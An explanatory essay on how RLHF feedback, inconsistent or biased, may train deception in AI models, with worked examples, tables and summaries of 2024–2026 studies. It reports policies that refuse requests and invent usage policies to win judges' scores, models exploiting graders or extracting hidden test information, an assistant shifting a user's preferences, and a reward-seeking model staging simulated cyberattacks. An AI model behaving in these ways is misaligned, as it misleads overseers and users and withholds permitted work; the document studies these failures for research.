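Cyclic preferences also make harm hard to define. Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. Suppose the chatbot charges Maria €10 each time it swaps her holiday for one she prefers by more than €10. Each swap, judged separately, makes her better off. After three swaps, she has her original holiday and €30 less. Under this proposal, the chatbot has harmed her if the three swaps count as one action, but not if they count as three.

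A system can also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that she is more satisfied when it soothes her health worries, so it soothes them and supports her unhealthy eating. In the end she is truly satisfied, though her earlier self might have been horrified. The assistant deceived her if it soothed her with false medical claims, but not if it changed her priorities without giving her a false belief.

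In this case we cannot detect the problem by telling her the facts and asking again, because she now approves of what the assistant did. Her requests from different months would also look inconsistent in a dataset, even if her preferences were coherent each time she made one.

In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob originally values each showing at −100 points, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. If the system scores each showing by his values at the time, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so converting him is the best strategy over any period longer than two steps.

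Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing evaluations should count. They find that each either risks encouraging undesirable influence or is too cautious. The strictest allows influence only if every version of the person considers the result at least as good as having no system. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this standard. The numbers also don't determine which changes are legitimate, since the same numbers could describe someone who dreads exercise until they take it up.

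They think ordinary RLHF resembles counting only the person's final evaluation, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. A model might therefore try to win approval by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Of these, hiding information is the clearest way to create a false belief, while flattery can work even on someone who recognizes it.

### Whether a learner could tell flattery from service

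If a rater often prefers answers that agree with her, a policy that agrees may be giving her what she wants or exploiting a weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that her behaviour alone cannot show which. They describe a person as a set of goals and a planner that turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any goals, some planner would produce that behaviour from those goals.

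For example, a rater who picks the agreeing answer 60% of the time fits all of these descriptions:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Agreement, by 0.41 points | With ordinary Boltzmann errors |
| Correction, by 1 point | With the same errors, plus a bias of 1.41 points towards agreement |
| Correction, by 0.41 points | Backwards, so that she more often picks what she wants less |
| Neither | Out of habit |

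Agreement serves her in the first row and works against her in the second and third. More observations of the same kind would not help, because the proof already assumes the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

The learner might then choose the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, some of the simplest explanations are absurd. One is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Reversing both the goals and the planner, as in the third row of the table, adds almost nothing to the program's length. They also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias.

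A learner that can't rule out any of the rater's possible goals can't avoid large mistakes. If the right answer is worth 1 point and the wrong one −1, always agreeing with the rater loses 2 points compared with the right answer when she wants correction. Agreeing half the time loses 1 point on average whether she wants agreement or correction, and no strategy has a better worst case.

Their most vivid example involves flattery. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet, which two opposite goals could explain. She may want his money and have worked out that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand.

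In practice we could watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already make many assumptions about what counts as rational when we interpret others this way. They call these normative assumptions and say that a learner needs some too.

The same goes for telling raters the relevant facts and asking them to choose again. This test assumes that a better-informed choice is better evidence of what someone wants, which is very reasonable but not proven by the choices themselves. Identifying belief-based deception depends less on such assumptions, because a developer can check the price of a trip without knowing anything about Maria, and can ask her what she thinks it costs.

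Uncertainty about goals also gives a system a reason to change people. Suppose it is 99% sure of a person's ordinary goals and can serve them with a value of 10. It could instead change her behaviour so that she pursues a new goal, and this would still serve her ordinary goals with a value of 9.5. There is a 1% chance that she wanted the new goal in that situation all along, in which case pursuing it would be worth 100. The expected value of changing her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the system would change her. Contradictory feedback could make this worse if it keeps the system from ruling out unlikely goals.

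### Reasons and standards

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a normative assumption that might help, which is that human errors come from making sensible use of limited time and attention. A learner that assumed this could give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, and it would have little reason to believe that someone chooses the opposite of what they prefer. Armstrong and Mindermann considered related ideas and judged them extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also thought these ideas assume that human goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false.

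Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences are the right target. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and they model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options on each value separately, weighs the values against each other where possible, then decides. Maria's cycle can arise in the second stage if she gives warmth, quiet and entertainment different weights in different comparisons, even if her rating of each option on each value stays the same.

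In the earlier cases, a false price corrupts the first stage because Maria evaluates a trip that isn't available at that price. A slanted framing may change how much weight she gives to rain, and the order of comparisons determines which choices she faces. The belief-based definition applies most clearly to the first stage, which doesn't require a coherent final ranking.

Sometimes the second stage has no answer. A person may neither prefer one of two options nor consider them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap. Suppose Maria can't rank a beach holiday against a city break, and still can't when the beach holiday includes free breakfast. If she has to choose on a form, she might pick the plain beach holiday over the city break, and the city break over the beach holiday with breakfast. She firmly prefers the beach holiday with breakfast to the plain one, so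 her preferences on paper form a cycle. But a chatbot that falsely promises breakfast still makes the beach holiday look better to her than it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI system be aligned with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. They see most ratings as judgments about a particular quality, such as how well an answer follows instructions, rather than as the rater's overall preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) interprets pairwise ratings the same way.

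If the standards for a travel assistant include accurate prices, the false price makes its answer look better than it is, even if nobody can rank Maria's holidays. This gives value-based definitions a fixed reference point again. But people still have to agree on the standards and check whether an answer meets them. A rater who can't see the real price will approve the false one whatever the standards are.

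### When beliefs are incoherent too

The reply that deception concerns beliefs assumes that the rater's beliefs are fairly clear. Suppose Maria read two brochures on different days and never compared them. She is 90% confident that a hotel is on the beach and 40% confident that it is not.

Lang and colleagues allow a rater's beliefs to be wrong in any way, as long as her probabilities add up to 100%. Maria thinks there is a 90% chance that the hotel is on the beach and a 40% chance that it is inland, which add up to 130% and make the hotel's apparent value meaningless. If it is worth 10 points on the beach and 0 inland, it looks worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points, less than another hotel that she knows is worth 9.5. Adding 5 points to every value should not change which hotel looks better, since only differences matter. But the first hotel now looks better, at 0.9 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 15.5 points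 compared with 14.5 for the other.

A belief-based definition can still consider one claim at a time. If the hotel is inland and the chatbot's description raised Maria's confidence that it is on the beach from 50% to 90%, the chatbot gave her a false belief. She also has some confidence in the truth, so it matters which belief affects her rating. If she approves of the answer because she expects a beach, and would withdraw her approval once she combined the information in the two brochures, training reinforces the false description because she believed it.

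An extreme case is a rater who believes whatever she read last. A chatbot could tell her early in its answer that the sea is an hour's drive away and end by saying that the hotel is on the beach. The answer contradicts itself and includes the truth, but it could still deceive her.

At the other extreme, a rater who accepted every claim and its opposite with equal confidence couldn't be deceived, because no answer would change her beliefs. Her feedback also couldn't train a policy to deceive, since the policy would gain nothing from telling her something false. Training can reinforce deception only if a rater's beliefs respond to what she reads and her ratings respond to her beliefs.

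Someone can also exploit a person's incoherent beliefs without giving them a false one. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention it as a standard argument for coherent probabilities. Given her confidence levels, Maria would pay €9 for a ticket worth €10 if the hotel is on the beach, and €4 for a ticket worth €10 if it isn't. If she buys both, she spends €13 and gets back €10, so she is certain to lose €3 even if the seller describes both tickets accurately.

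### Which versions of the claim survive

A rater with cyclic preferences can have false beliefs and reward a policy for causing them, so the sceptic's argument fails. The claim that inconsistent feedback necessarily trains deception is therefore meaningful, but the cycle among accurate summaries is still a counterexample.

The claim that inconsistent feedback always trains deception could be true only if "deception" included any behaviour that takes advantage of a rater's contradictions. That definition would cover the hidden order, the paid swaps and the Dutch book, none of which needs to create a false belief. Even under that definition, the policy would need some control over which choices people face, and it usually lacks this in standard RLHF.

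Two weaker claims are more plausible. Contradictory preferences can make manipulation easier for systems that hold long conversations or choose which options to show. They can also make deception harder to detect, because a developer who sees a rater reverse a choice may not know whether the rater learned a fact, changed her mind or never had a settled preference.

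## What making feedback more consistent does to deception

Making the labels more consistent should reduce deception if inconsistency causes it. If blind spots are the cause, consistency should have little effect and better-informed raters should help. In the beach-date example, raters who cannot see the original post prefer the summary with the invented relationship 80% of the time. A developer could record the majority verdict of three raters for each comparison, show raters the post, or do both. As before, the penalty weight β is 0.2 and the starting model writes the false summary 1% of the time.

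| What the developer does | Labels that favour the false summary | Chance that two labels conflict | False summary's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 32% | 91% |
| Records the majority of three raters | 90% | 19% | 99.8% |
| Shows raters the post | 20% | 32% | 0.001% |
| Both | 10% | 19% | 0.00002% |

Majority voting removes about two-fifths of the contradictions but makes the deception worse. Showing raters the post leaves just as many contradictions but nearly eliminates the false summary. The developer could offset the stronger signal from majority voting by raising β to 0.31, but that would only bring the rate of the false summary back down to 91%.

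Real interventions rarely separate the two causes this neatly. Hurried raters may make more random errors and also miss more made-up claims, so removing those raters would reduce both problems. If deception then fell, the fall alone would not show which reduction had caused it.

### What averaging removes

Suppose n raters score the same summary. Each score contains the same shared bias s, plus an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The random error in the average shrinks to σ/√n, but the bias stays at s. The average squared error is therefore

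$$s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In an earlier example, a vivid detail added 0.4 points to every judgment and the random error was about 1 point.

| Raters | Typical random error in the average | Shared bias | Bias as a share of the squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 99% |

Adding raters makes the average rating more accurate, but almost all of the remaining error is the kind a policy can exploit.

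Averaging also removes bias when raters' biases cancel out. If half the raters add 0.4 points for vivid detail and half deduct 0.4, the average bias is zero. If 60% add and 40% deduct, it is 0.08. These raters disagree more than raters who all like vivid detail, yet their average is more accurate. A developer who dropped the 40% for disagreeing with the majority would raise the bias from 0.08 to 0.4.

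Panels of model judges show how much shared error can matter. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, n judges provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them worth 2.18 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

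Choosing more varied judges does not necessarily solve this. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. Using stronger judges helps more. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) padded answers with harmless text and found that a measure of bias towards longer answers fell from 0.547 when a small model was the judge to about 0.13 when a much stronger one was. Majority voting helped little because the judges' errors were highly correlated.

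### Filtering, guidelines and reconciliation

Filtering out raters who guess at random can strengthen deception. Suppose a third of the raters guess and the rest, who cannot see the post, prefer the false summary 80% of the time. Training then raises the false summary's share from 1% to 41%, or to 91% if the guessers are removed.

A filter based on retests can also remove the wrong people. A rater who never opens the post picks the false summary 80% of the time, and one who always opens it picks the false summary 20% of the time. Both repeat their choice in 68% of retests. A rater who opens the post half the time repeats her choice in only 50%, so the filter would drop her and keep the rater who never checks. Filtering can still help if the inconsistent raters lean towards bad outputs, as they may have in the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied.

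*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops corrections for random errors in automatic graders. The corrections improved training with both artificial and real grader errors, but like those for human feedback, they leave a shared bias in place.

The effect of stricter guidelines depends on their content. A guideline to prefer the summary with more specific details would make raters agree more often and reward the invented relationship. A guideline to check every detail against the post could also increase agreement, but it would do so by changing what raters know.

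Rater-specific models can help if developers use them to discount raters who miss fabricated claims, but they can do harm if developers use them to train a policy that tells each person what that person already believes.

Developers could also show raters their contradictions and ask for a consistent ranking. Wu suggests tournaments with consistency checks, or asking raters to commit to explicit criteria before they choose. In the case of the cycle among three accurate summaries, this would give the reward model a ranking to learn but would not affect deception, since there was none. If one of the summaries is false, asking for a consistent ranking helps only if it leads the rater to reread the post. She may also make up a ranking on the spot, since people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had not made.

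### One model as the judge

Using a single model as the judge removes disagreement between raters, and developers can make its verdicts almost perfectly repeatable. Wu tested whether models would stick to such verdicts after a follow-up message. Fifteen models from eight providers each judged 200 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset and explained their choices. Wu then calmly told them they had made the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked them to elaborate.

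Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models could still see their earlier explanations, so Wu repeated the test with first answers that contained only the choice. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, but only four of the fifteen models showed a statistically significant rise, and six still caught almost every false attribution. Some models had apparently been checking the claim against their own explanations, while others could work out from the original answers what they had chosen.

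Open pressure had a much larger effect. The median model switched 91% of the time when Wu praised the other answer. Models that had reliably corrected a false account of their choice still changed that choice when someone disagreed. A judge can give consistent verdicts on identical text and still change its verdict when someone adds a sentence.

In training, the policy writes part of the text that the judge sees, so it can influence the judge's score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied how policies use this influence in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores. Some judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores.

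Policies trained with the direct judges earned rising scores from those judges, but their scores from the large model eventually fell. Giving the direct judges detailed scoring criteria did not fix this. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very well even with the large model, partly because they learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that prohibited it, and add an assessment saying that the refusal was appropriate.

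This strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of the benchmark's creative writing comparisons. The researchers had already added instructions to their judges' prompts to guard against outputs written to win high scores.

The invented policy meets the definition of deception used here if the judge scored the refusal highly because it believed the policy was real. Liu and colleagues describe the outputs as deceiving the judges, but repeating the test after telling the judges the real policy would show more clearly whether they did. In any case, disagreement between raters cannot explain the behaviour, because the smaller judges all learned from a single model's scores.

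### Graders that follow fixed rules

Some automatic graders, such as test programs, always give the same output the same reward. A wrong answer that passes a test program may deceive people who trust the result, but it does not deceive the program, which has no beliefs. These graders are still useful for testing what causes deception because researchers can control exactly which errors the graders make.

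In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two language models to add and subtract decimals. With a correct grader, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. Moderate rates of random error in the rewards slowed learning but hardly changed the final result. Consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format also only delayed learning, because the models learned to use another format.

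Consistently accepting wrong answers did more damage. When the grader accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off below what it reached with the correct grader. The models mostly kept reasoning correctly and just added the word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero, as the models had learned to write Python-like code and make up its output.

Another grader accepted answers slightly above or below the correct one. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept near misses on only one side. This removed some of the grader's errors but made the results worse, apparently because the remaining errors all pushed the models in the same direction. A developer who compared the two graders by their initial error rates would have picked the worse one.

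*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested more directly which errors are worth removing. The researchers trained a tiny model on multiplication with a grader that accepted two wrong answers to each problem, one that was the same for every problem and one that varied. They then compared two ways of fixing the grader that removed equally many errors. Accuracy reached 98.7% when they removed the shared wrong answer and 90.9% when they removed the varied ones. With a higher learning rate, the gap grew from 8 to 38 percentage points.

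At the higher learning rate, most of the gap arose because training on one problem affected the model's answers to others. When the common wrong answer was accepted on one problem, the model became more likely to give it on the rest. Training might reinforce flattery in the same way, since flattery can earn approval on many different requests, but results from a model with about 100,000 parameters are weak evidence about chatbots.

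Other experiments had similar results. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared exact rewards with those from an overly lenient grader, which reduced true performance in every replication run. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that realistic bugs in graders for mathematics, code and software commands could produce high rewards for mostly incorrect outputs.

Finished models also exploit automatic tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding models tests that conflict with the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests.

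The cheating was common enough to make METR's main result unreliable. METR estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers neither figure robust. The evaluation did not compare training methods, so it cannot show what kind of feedback led to the cheating. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

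Learning to exploit a grader may affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), other kinds of misbehaviour increased when models began to exploit their graders, but not in training runs where they never learned to do so. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a large model trained on 80 tasks with known loopholes. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulated tests but behaved well where there was no clear grader.

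### Giving evaluators more information

Better information can reduce deception while making feedback less consistent. Suppose raters of the beach-date summaries cannot see the post, but an assistant checks it and warns a random subset of them about the invented relationship. Warned raters pick the false summary 20% of the time, and the others pick it 80% of the time.

| Comparisons with a warning | Chance that two labels conflict | False summary's share after training |
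|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 91% |
| 25% | 46% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% |
| 75% | 46% | 0.05% |
| All | 32% | 0.001% |

With warnings on half the comparisons, the labels look like guesses, yet training no longer favours the false summary.

Egashira and colleagues tried something similar by replacing the faulty grader with a correct one at some training steps. The same wrong answer could earn a reward at one step and none at another. Where training had stalled, using the correct grader every tenth step was mostly enough to restore progress. Where accuracy had collapsed, this only slowed the collapse slightly, but using the correct grader every second step prevented it. In most cases the models kept the behaviour that fooled the faulty grader and combined it with correct reasoning.

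*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes checking only some responses and using the results to correct training. In simple decision problems where each choice earns an immediate reward, this reduced exploitation of the grader and increased correctness. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, which rewarded programs for passing all the tests instead of two, people also wrongly approved far fewer programs.

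These experiments gave automatic graders better information or replaced them with better graders, but human raters may ignore a warning or lack the time to check it. An assistant can also have blind spots. If it always catches invented dates but never invented feelings, training can still reward invented feelings. Every rater who relies on that assistant will miss the same things, so adding more raters would not help.

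A rater may already know that the user is wrong and still prefer the answer that agrees with the user. More information would not change her choice either, though that answer does not deceive her.
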